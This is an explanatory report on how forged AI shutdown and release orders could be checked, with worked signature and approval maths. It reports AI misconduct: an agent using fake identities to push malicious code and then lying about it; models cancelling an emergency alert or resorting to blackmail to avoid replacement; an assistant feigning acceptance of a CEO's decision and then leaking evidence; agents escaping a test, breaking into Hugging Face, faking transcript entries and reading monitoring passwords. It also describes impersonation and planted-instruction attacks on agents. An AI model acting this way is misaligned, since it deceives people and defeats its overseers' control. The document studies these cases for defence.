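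Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate isn't reliable, even for these conditions, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

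In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code.

When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, claimed the malicious part had got in by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. The Record reported that it timed these endorsements to look like independent feedback. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

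It is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Almost all of the public account also comes from AISI, which declined an interview with Scientific American but plans an outside review. But the behaviour has also occurred outside that week and in models other than Anthropic's. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

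*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity systems for AI agents, distinguishes two forms of spoofing: running many accounts that are each valid, and impersonating one registered agent without its credentials. The agent in AISI's test did the first. Anyone can open a GitHub account under a made-up name, so fifty invented programmers can look like a crowd of supporters. A forged police request is different because, even if an agent invented fifty deputies, the Jacksonville sheriff's office could say that none of them work there.

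Invented people would be more useful against a company that lets the sender choose who confirms a request. If a reviewer reaches a supervisor through the contact details in the request, one agent could play both the officer and the supervisor, writing in a different style for each and replying at any hour.

The incident also led cybersecurity specialists to warn of the danger of approvals that depend on one person's judgement, according to *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026). The person responsible in this incident judged correctly, but AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

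### How persuasive AI is in writing

A forger has to convince someone, and AI is now better at that in text than skilled people are, at least on political questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

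| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

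In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were poor at noticing the false ones.

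This should worry a company whose reviewers discuss emergencies with officers in a chat window. It is less worrying if the officer has to fill in a short form, which leaves an AI little room to pile up claims. It is also hard to say how many reviewers an AI would fool because, unlike reviewers, the participants had no training in spotting fraud, had no police station to call, and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

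When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after an AI had tried to persuade them, most of the effect on their opinions had gone. This fading would not protect a reviewer, because a forger needs the reviewer to stay convinced only until the data is released.

### Cancelling a call for help

The closest published test of whether an AI would send a false release instruction is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which involves an ambulance call. Researchers had AI models monitor email at a fictional company and told them to serve American interests. They then gave each model information that an executive planned to replace it with one that had different goals.

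The executive became trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, which set off an automated alert to the emergency services. The model could cancel the alert with an override code meant for drills and false alarms. Its instructions said to cancel only if it was certain the alarm was false, and warned that cancelling might endanger people in the building.

The ten models cancelled the alert 59 percent of the time on average, and most did so in more than half of their runs. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 93, Claude Opus 4 in 65, GPT-4.1 in 54, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22, GPT-4.5 in seven and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in about zero. Anthropic left out any model that cancelled more than 1 percent of alerts when it had no conflict with the executive, because it might have misunderstood the scenario.

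The models did not need to forge anything, because the company had given them the power to cancel alerts. The cancellation was authentic, but the reason given for it was false, as when a corrupt police officer sends a request under his own name. Calling back the sender would not have saved the executive, and somebody would have had to look in the server room.

In another of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Claude Sonnet 3.6 came closer to forgery. After learning that the executive was having an affair, it emailed his wife as an automated "Security System" and cited a company policy that did not exist. The sender and the claim of authority were both false, but the email contained no order.

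Anthropic called the ambulance scenario "extremely contrived" and said that nobody should give current models such a role. Willison also called it "particularly contrived". Anthropic had designed its scenarios so that causing harm looked like the only way for the model to protect its goals. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, took the results more seriously and concluded that current models had "virtually no hard red lines" when their survival or goals were at stake.

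Willison's objection is a good reason not to treat 59 percent as a forecast. A real model would usually have other options, and its operator should never let it cancel an ambulance on its own. But an artificial test can also make a model look safer than it is. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested.

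Newer models do better on parts of the experiment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely. In a longer account, Anthropic said that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas had reduced the misbehaviour to zero. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times and saw no harmful actions, but called for harder and less public tests, which is sensible because a model may have learned the right answer to a famous scenario. There appears to be no newer public run of the ambulance test.

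A simulation reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) suggests that anyone trying to stop an AI also can't treat its polite reply as evidence that it has stopped. A model playing an assistant called Atlas raised an ethical concern, and the fictional chief executive told it that he had decided to proceed. Atlas replied that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, helped a junior employee leak the evidence, perhaps for admirable reasons.

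### When an AI receives the order

Kodex already uses AI to read official requests, and an official may also be trying to shut down an AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents respond to impostors. They gave several agents email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to trick them.

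One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the impostor as Chris. It began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access.

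Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one found this gap. A human forger may give up out of boredom or worry about leaving traces, but an AI could easily keep trying, which would make any check that occasionally fails much less useful.

A researcher later used the same disguise to report an emergency. She told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The name is Hebrew for "wicked Haman", the villain of the Book of Esther, and might have made a person hesitate. Within minutes, people who had received Ash's urgent email were contacting the researcher.

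The agents resisted other tricks. One rejected more than a dozen messages made to look like commands from a system administrator, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". A request to send an email that appeared to come from someone else's account also failed, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise.

Two agents, Doug and Mira, passed a harder test but relied on a flawed check. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still using it, and took the reply as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. ICICI Bank made a similar mistake when it queried a suspicious release instruction by writing to the hijacked police mailbox it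 came from.

Doug and Mira also congratulated each other on spotting the trick, but their agreement added no evidence because both had relied on the same account. They rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so a genuine owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained control of them.

This was a small exploratory study, so it cannot show how often such attacks work. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tried different tricks on Ash than on the other two, so the results don't show that one model is safer than the other.

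Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person can see what the AI is about to do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) turned several of the incidents with Ash and the other agents into scripted tests and added new ones. In one test, the agent describes the email its user expects while the real message goes to an attacker. Similarly, a reviewer at a company that uses AI to prepare disclosures could read an accurate-looking summary of a request and approve the release without ever seeing the address the data would go to.

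Another scripted test reuses an old approval so that an $80 payment goes through twice. Release instructions have the same weakness. If officials lift a restriction on Monday and reimpose it on Tuesday, a copy of Monday's message still has a genuine signature.

### What an AI would still have to steal

No AI agent appears to have sent a forged government order to a company. The nearest example in the *Agents of Chaos* study was an email in which an AI agent called Ash tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down. Ash was following an instruction that a researcher had planted in a document it treated as its rules. Criminals may well use AI to write their forgeries already, but the companies that receive them would seldom be able to tell.

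Better writing would remove some of the clues that have exposed forgers. An AI would not have misspelled Southwark on Moore's bail notice or sent ICICI an email with a blank subject line. But better writing would not fix a web address that doesn't end in "gov.in", or change the fact that the Junagadh police had no authority to lift a freeze that another agency had imposed.

An AI could do damage by sending many forged requests, even if every one failed. If it sent Verizon as many plausible emergency requests as the company already receives, Verizon would need twice as long to check them all, and a detective looking for a kidnapped child would have to wait behind the fakes. A request portal limits this problem, because the company can ignore messages from senders who have no account.

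An AI cannot get a secret signing key, or access to a computer that an officer has registered, just by writing well. It would have to steal them or get help from someone who has them. That is no longer far-fetched, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR, a group that tests AI models. With a police officer's stolen login, an AI could send its request from a genuine account, as human criminals already do.

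It is easier to persuade a colleague to vouch for something than to hand over a key. An AI posing as a detective might convince a real sergeant that an invented kidnapping had happened, and the sergeant would then confirm it in good faith when the company rang. To catch this, the sergeant would have to speak to the detective in person, or on a number already in the station's records, before agreeing to vouch for the case.

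## What could fake shutdown or release orders do while an AI is being contained?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Four days later OpenAI worked out that the intruders were probably its own agents, which had escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills. Forged orders appear to have played no part. But for about a week Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was fighting, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone, so either company would have found it hard to recognise a confident message from an impostor as fake.

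### Who contacted whom

Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to lock them out of a customer's computing environment that they were using as a base, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell them which AI model was responsible.

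OpenAI then got in touch, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into the company's network. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

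By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced the connection on 21 July. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

OpenAI's account of those days does not explain how either company confirmed who was calling. The matching credentials were good evidence that both investigations were about the same theft, but they could not prove that the caller worked for OpenAI, because the agents had the credentials too. The agents had posted some on a message board that about 1,200 agents used.

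Hugging Face could safely cancel a stolen credential no matter who asked. A caller who can recite a secret password has shown that it has leaked, so the company should cancel it even if the caller is the thief. Few emergency orders are safe to follow without knowing who sent them. For example, a caller can name a server and ask a company to switch it off without giving any evidence of what the server is doing.

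OpenAI decided for itself what to shut down. Its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The pauses that AI companies reported later in 2026 were also their own decisions. None of these decisions tested whether a company would recognise a genuine government order or reject a forged one.

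### Stop and go orders among the agents

The agents ran into a version of the same problem. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted instructions such as HOLD, GO, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling each other's work, but any agent could post under any name.

On 13 July one agent admitted that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, setting off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day and at least 19 agents that had published keys for checking them. A signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had published the key, but not that the agent had been honest about its name. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

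Agents also had to decide whether to treat silence as permission. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another could not reach the agent in charge of a shared file, so it announced a countdown and then replaced the file. The missing agent later returned and thanked it. An engineer who cannot reach a supervisor at 3 a.m. faces a similar choice, and a forger would benefit if the engineer took silence as permission.

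METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to search about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warned that it had made mistakes. These stories are therefore less certain than if a person had read every transcript in full.

### Four possible deceptions

A forger, whether an AI system or a person exploiting the confusion, could try to stop the defenders, declare the danger over too early, change an order's target, or send so many fakes that nobody believes a real order. These are possibilities, not things the agents did. AI agents have invented people to deceive a stranger, but METR found that when these agents reasoned about faking records, the aim was to fool their test's automated scorer, not people. The closest they came to deceiving Hugging Face's staff was proposing a code change with a false, harmless-sounding description, and the change never took effect.

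### A stop aimed at the defenders

A false order to stop could take away the tools responders are using to contain the AI. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to a freely available model on its own computers. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI turned off the filters for them.

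A forger could exploit the same confusion by sending an AI provider a fake police order to suspend a customer for hacking. If the customer is investigating an attack, the provider will find attack commands in the account and may take them as proof. Checking the evidence would then make the forged order more convincing, unlike in the attack on Tor.

The provider could expose the forgery by calling the police agency on a published number. It should also call the customer's security team, in case the police are real but have misunderstood the situation. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, so OpenAI's staff have some reason to expect attack code from that customer.

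A short interruption could matter because the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several of its computer clusters. An outage as long as Kodex's, which lasted almost four hours, would have covered nearly a third of that time.

A victim that has reported an attack to the police expects to hear from them, so a false instruction to leave the servers untouched as evidence might not surprise it. The victim can check the instruction by calling the officer who took its report.

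### A false all-clear

A false all-clear is meant to get a restriction lifted while the AI can still do harm. Staff can also give a wrong all-clear in good faith, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using a software store as a message board, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

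A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it, and the company rebuilt it and blocked the route they had used. The company let the tests resume on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not grasped that agents were communicating with each other. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

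The approval to resume was authentic and presumably came from someone with the authority to give it, but its grounds were wrong. A call-back would not have caught the mistake, so somebody also has to check that the danger is over.

That check has to use records the AI could not have altered. Some of the agents had found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, though all were small, obvious experiments. On 19 July, agents read passwords belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If an intruder had been able to use them to change the tool's reports, a false all-clear would have been much more believable.

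Even a message that appears to come from a colleague might be fake. During the attack, agents obtained every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If any of those tokens allowed posting, an agent could have posted a false all-clear where staff would expect to see a real one. A responder could have exposed the fake by speaking to the supposed sender in person or by phone.

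If a fake release order had restored their access, some agents would have been ready to use it. When Hugging Face cut them off, two decided to wait, and one of those two thought the service was just overloaded. Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store and used them to regain control of it.

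### A changed target or scope

A forger could also alter a genuine order so that it harms a bystander or leaves part of the AI running. Hugging Face's published timeline named Modal as the place the attack was launched from. Modal replied that the agents had used a single customer's application, which the customer had left open to anyone on the internet, and that no other customers were affected. An order to disconnect Modal, instead of that one application, would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

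An order that is too narrow may be harder to notice. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the family of models involved was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another, little-used version that they had accidentally overlooked. A forger could leave a model running in the same way by deleting one line from the list of models to shut down.

If a reviewer only asks an agency whether it sent a shutdown order, the agency will truthfully say yes, and the reviewer would not discover that the target had been changed. The reviewer has to read the exact target back to the person who issued the order, then check it against the company's own records.

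Even a genuine order can also protect the wrong software if that software is mislabeled. From 9 July, agents worked to place their own software in OpenAI's store under the name of a trusted program. They succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. An engineer following a genuine order to spare the trusted program could have spared the agents' version.

### Many fakes

The last deception works even if nobody obeys a forged order. The forgeries take up staff time, and staff come to expect fakes. Suppose a cloud provider receives 50 shutdown orders in one morning and only one is real. A reviewer who has checked 40 and found them all forged may delete the next without checking it, even though it could be the real one.

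A small, accidental version of this happened on the agents' message board. Some agents set up alarms to learn when the scorer read a certain file, then set them off by touching the file themselves and had to apologise to the others for the false reports. The others could easily have taken a genuine alarm during this time for another mistake.

A forger might also send a warning that the real order was fake. The warning would seem helpful, but anyone fooled by it would restore the service, so it needs the same checks as a release instruction.

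The best check on a forged order is a list of the orders an agency has issued, which companies can consult without relying on the messages they receive. With such a list, a reviewer could find the real order among 50 messages in a few minutes. India's published suspension orders could serve this purpose if officials posted them before delivery. Without a list, the agency would need enough staff to answer calls from dozens of companies at once.

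### When is a check worth the delay?

Whether to check an order before obeying it depends on how likely the order is to be genuine and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that an order is genuine, D the harm of delaying a genuine order, C the harm of obeying a forgery, and q the share of forgeries that the check catches.

A company that never checks obeys every forgery, so its expected loss per order is (1 − p)C. A company that checks delays the genuine orders and still obeys the forgeries its check misses. Its expected loss is pD + (1 − p)(1 − q)C. Comparing the two, checking pays when

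(1 − p)qC > pD.

With a check that catches 90 percent of forgeries, the harm of obeying a forgery has to exceed these multiples of D:

| Chance that the order is genuine (p) | Checking pays if C is greater than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1D |
| 70% | 2.6D |
| 90% | 10D |
| 99% | 110D |

The inputs are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real shutdown orders. Kodex's 30 percent failure rate is not a rate of forgery, so it would not justify using 70 percent.

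The formula also leaves out genuine orders that a check wrongly rejects. If a check rejects one genuine order in 100, and ignoring an order does 100 times as much harm as delaying it, including these rejections roughly doubles the expected harm from checking a genuine order. The figures in the right-hand column also roughly double.

How much harm a delay does can change within minutes. On 11 July, an agent first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. GMT. Production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. A ten-minute phone call to verify an order would have left time to act before the credentials spread, but a half-hour check would not have.

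### Why last year's average can mislead

A company might estimate p from its records, but that estimate could be wrong during a crisis because forgers can choose when to send their orders. Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders in a year and ten are forged, so 99 percent are genuine. If eight of the forgeries arrive during one crisis week, along with 12 genuine orders, only 60 percent of that week's orders are genuine. Checking an order that week would be worthwhile if C were more than about 1.7D, compared with 110D using the figures for the whole year.

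A forger also has the most to gain during a crisis, because staff are expecting urgent orders and the person who usually handles them may be busy. A company that stops checking orders whenever its average looks good gives the forger another reason to wait for a crisis. Verizon has no shutdown orders on record, so it has no average to use.

### Separate sums for shutdown and release

Delaying a genuine shutdown order leaves the AI running, while obeying a forged one causes a needless outage. The harms are roughly reversed for release orders. Delaying a genuine one prolongs an outage, while obeying a forged one may let the AI out of containment. The example below uses invented units of harm and assumes a check that catches 90 percent of forgeries.

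| | Shutdown order | Release instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of delaying a genuine order (D) | 10 | 1 |
| Harm of obeying a forgery (C) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Check first unless the chance that it is genuine exceeds | 82% | 99.9% |

A company that used the shutdown figure for everything would release the AI on a message it was only 85 percent sure was genuine. The figures would be very different for other cases. A false stop order aimed at the defenders could do far more than 50 units of harm, and leaving a hospital's telephones disconnected for another ten minutes could do far more than one unit.

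The formula compares checking first with never checking, but a company can sometimes stop a system first and check afterwards, as with an escalator. OpenAI now takes a similar approach to its internal alarms. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also plans to specify who can order a pause and who can approve a restart.

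Doing the same with a release instruction would be much riskier, because the AI might copy data or steal new passwords before the company found the forgery.

### Orders from another country

A company that receives an order from a foreign police force may not know whom to call. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, gives governments a partial answer by requiring each country that joins to have a contact point that the others can reach at any hour. In urgent cases a country can request help by email or fax if the method is secure enough, and the country receiving the request can require formal confirmation afterwards.

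The contacts help police preserve data, collect evidence and find suspects. They could also help establish whether a foreign shutdown order was authentic. If an American cloud provider received an order that seemed to come from Germany, it could ask the US authorities, who could check with their German counterparts. But even if the German authorities confirmed the order, German police might have no authority over a computer in Ohio. Each extra call also adds delay, which increases the harm.

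China has not joined that convention. In September 2026 the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. If a message warned that a Chinese AI system was attacking American networks, officials could use the channel to ask whether Beijing had sent it. The channel would need staff around the clock, since noon in Washington in summer is midnight in Beijing. Someone would still have to pass the answer to the company running the system, which would need its own way to confirm that the call came from its government.

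Such a channel would be much less useful for judging whether the claims behind a message are true. A government that wanted to slow down a rival could send an authentic warning about a danger it had invented, or deny a real attack by one of its own systems, and its officials would confirm the false claim by telephone.

The recipient of a warning would need technical evidence that its own engineers could check. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations because both had found the same stolen credentials and outside account. Two governments could compare evidence in the same way without trusting each other. But each would have to reveal something about its networks, so it might prefer to leave a warning unconfirmed.

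## What makes an emergency channel harder to forge?

An emergency channel is harder to forge when the agency and the company agree before a crisis on who may send an order, how the company will recognise it and whom it will call to confirm it. An impostor then has to defeat several checks, some of which depend on people and equipment they cannot easily reach.

### One order from issue to restoration

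Suppose a national cybersecurity agency has the legal power to make a cloud provider disconnect computers that are attacking others. In January, staff from both sides meet and exchange rosters. The agency's roster names the officials who may approve a shutdown order or a release instruction, with their telephone numbers and the codes for checking their signatures. The provider's roster names the engineers who may receive an order. They meet in person because a forger who got his own number onto the roster could answer every later call made to verify an order. Someone rings each number every three months so that the roster doesn't become outdated, as SOP 303's contact list may have done.

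One afternoon in June, the agency finds an AI system attacking hospitals from 40 of the provider's machines. At 2 p.m. an officer drafts order number 17. The officer lists the machines by the provider's own labels, sets out the evidence, and tells the provider to disconnect them from the internet but leave them running for investigators to examine. This narrow scope limits the damage if the order is a mistake. The officer also specifies that nobody may act on the order after 2:30.

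Three of the agency's five approvers read the order and sign it. The provider's software checks their signatures and confirms that it has not already received an order 17. The order's number and deadline stop a thief from reusing a copy of a genuine order next week, when the same machines may belong to another customer.

The provider has agreed to disconnect up to 50 machines for 30 minutes on valid signatures alone. An engineer disconnects the machines at 2:06, then calls the agency at the number in the roster, over a telephone network that did not carry the order. She reads the list of machines to an official who was not one of the three signers. If nobody can confirm the order within the 30 minutes, her manager decides whether to keep the machines disconnected, based on the provider's own evidence.

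Both sides record the order in a log. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry leaves codes that no longer match. Each side keeps its own copy of the log, because an intruder who controlled the only copy could recalculate every code.

At 8 p.m., officials who did not approve the shutdown review it. They find that 38 machines are clean and two are still running the AI. They issue order 18, a release instruction for the 38 clean machines. The order needs four signatures and a call-back before the provider reconnects anything.

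The disconnection is reviewed at a fixed time but does not end automatically. India's suspension orders expire, which protects the public from an endless outage. If an order against an attacking AI expired too, a saboteur could free the AI just by preventing officials from renewing the order. If a review does not happen on time, the agency's director should have to step in.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What can get past it |
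|---|---|---|
| Roster | An order from someone with no role in the process | An order from a listed official's stolen account |
| Digital signature | An invented order or an altered target | An order signed with a stolen key |
| Number and deadline | A copy of an old order | A new forgery |
| Call-back | An order the agency never sent | A false story the agency believes |
| Several approvals | An order from one corrupt or deceived official | A hoax that deceives all the approvers |
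| Narrow scope | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Any forgery against the named target |
| Log | A later change to the record | A false entry made at the time |
| Scheduled review | A mistake that comes to light later | A shutdown that does its harm within hours |

### How a digital signature works

Each approver has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the provider. To sign an order, her software reduces the text to a number called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one machine listed in the order. It then combines the fingerprint with her private key to produce the signature. The provider uses her public key to recover the fingerprint from the signature and compares it with the fingerprint of the order it received.

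Small numbers can show how RSA, a widely used signing method, works. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the order's fingerprint is 4. To sign the order, the software multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the provider multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. If a forger has changed the target so that the order's fingerprint is 5, the signature still yields 4 and the provider rejects the order.

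Anyone could break this toy key, because 33 is 3 times 11 and those factors reveal the private key. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to have factored.

An attacker can steal a private key more easily than calculate it, so an approver can keep hers on a smart card that signs without revealing the key. If she loses the card, she tells the agency's key office, which confirms her identity and revokes the key by marking it invalid in a directory. The provider checks that directory before accepting any signature.

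A thief who steals an approver's signing card could backdate a forged order to before the theft. The provider should therefore go by the time the order entered the log, not the date written on it. The key office also has to check every order signed since the approver last had her card. It has to register her new key in person, because otherwise a thief could report the real key stolen and offer his own as the replacement.

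Revocation does nothing if the provider cannot reach the directory, so a thief might block the connection. While the directory is unavailable, the provider could still accept a 30-minute pause but should refuse any release instruction.

### Senator Wyden's bill

US courts digitally sign few of their orders. Senator Ron Wyden's office said in *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021) that forgers usually copied and pasted judges' signatures. Wyden's bill, the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021), would have required digital signatures on warrants, surveillance orders and takedown orders in federal, state and tribal courts.

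The government would have run a free signing service for the courts, and companies could have checked signatures at no cost. Each federal court would have needed a written plan for lost or stolen keys, updated at least every two years.

The bill would also have barred courts from punishing a company for ignoring an unsigned order. A company that handed over data or removed content because of an unsigned order would have lost several of the legal protections it can claim now. A reviewer with doubts would have had good reason to wait, whereas current law mainly protects companies that comply. The bill made exceptions for times when a court's signing system had failed.

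According to the bill's findings, subpoenas from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which presumably inherited SOP 303, already need a digital signature to be valid.

The requirement would have caught Michael Arnstein, who forged a federal judge's signature to hide bad reviews. It would not have applied to emergency data requests, which courts do not issue, or to a state adviser's order to shut down a phone network. When reports of forged emergency requests appeared in 2022, Wyden told KrebsOnSecurity that he had already written legislation against forged warrants and subpoenas. That legislation would not have covered emergency requests.

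The bill would also have been slow to take effect. The government would have had two years to write the technical standards, and federal courts would then have had four years to start signing all the orders the bill covered. A ban on unsigned orders would have followed two years later, though the courts' governing body could have delayed it by two more years. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the ban would have begun in 2029, or in 2031 with the delay.

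Congress did not pass the bill. ProPublica's *S.2547* lists no action after 29 July 2021, when the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023, and no senator appears to have reintroduced it.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key on a particular text. It doesn't show who used the key, or why.

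Suppose an intruder has taken over an approver's computer. The screen shows her an order to disconnect 40 machines, while the intruder's software sends her card a different order covering 4,000. She enters her PIN, the card signs the second order, and the provider's check succeeds. She could avoid this by reading the order on a separate device before signing. If her key is stored in an online account protected by a password, the intruder can log in and sign orders himself without tricking her.

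An officer might use his own signing card to approve an unjustified emergency order because he was bribed, or because faked attack records convinced him that the order was needed. In either case, the provider would find nothing wrong with the signature.

### Any three of five

Requiring several approvals makes it harder for one corrupt or careless official to cause a shutdown. But it can also stop an agency from issuing a genuine order when approvers are ill, asleep or out of reach.

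If an order needs signatures from any three of five approvers, a forger has to compromise three of them. Blocking a genuine order requires three approvers to be unavailable, because if only two are, the other three can still sign. In general, if an order needs k of n signatures, forging one takes k compromised approvers and blocking one takes n − k + 1 unavailable ones.

The table below assumes that each approver has a 2 percent chance of being compromised and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. Both figures are invented.

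| Signatures needed | Compromised approvers needed to forge an order | Unavailable approvers needed to block one | Chance that a forger has enough | Chance that a genuine order is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |

Requiring sign-off from three of five approvers, instead of from a single approver, cuts the chance of forgery from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 13,000 and makes a genuine order much less likely to get stuck.

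But these figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent. Suppose all five use the same login system, and there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder takes it over and can sign as any of them. The chance of forgery then rises to at least 1 percent, more than a hundred times the figure in the table. A power cut could also make all five unavailable if they work in one building. Five approvers in different offices, with different equipment, would protect an agency better than ten in the same office.

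Compromised approvers can also refuse to sign. If an order needs signatures from three of five approvers, an attacker who controls two of them cannot forge an order but can block a genuine one when a third approver is on a plane and can't be reached.

The approvers also have to look at the evidence separately. If the second and third sign because the first did, only one person has checked the order.

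### Easy to stop, hard to release

An agency could require different numbers of signatures for different orders, such as two for a shutdown and four for a release. Under the invented figures above, a genuine shutdown order would get stuck about one time in 2,200, and a genuine release order about one time in 12. A forger would need four compromised approvers to free the AI. The more frequent delays to genuine releases are tolerable if waiting only prolongs a minor inconvenience.

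This rule works well for a pause like the provider's 30-minute one. A false alarm disconnects at most 50 machines, which lose no data or running programs, and the engineer can reconnect them in moments. But a forger with enough stolen keys could send a new order each time a pause ended and keep the machines offline all day. The provider should therefore allow only one unconfirmed pause of the same machines per day.

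The rule fails when stopping a service is what the attacker wants, as with a forged order to cut off the investigators chasing an AI, or when lives depend on the service, as with a hospital's telephones. The agency and the provider should list such services in advance and require a call-back before anyone stops them. A release that restores a hospital's telephones also should not have to wait for four signatures if engineers can reconnect them and leave everything else isolated.

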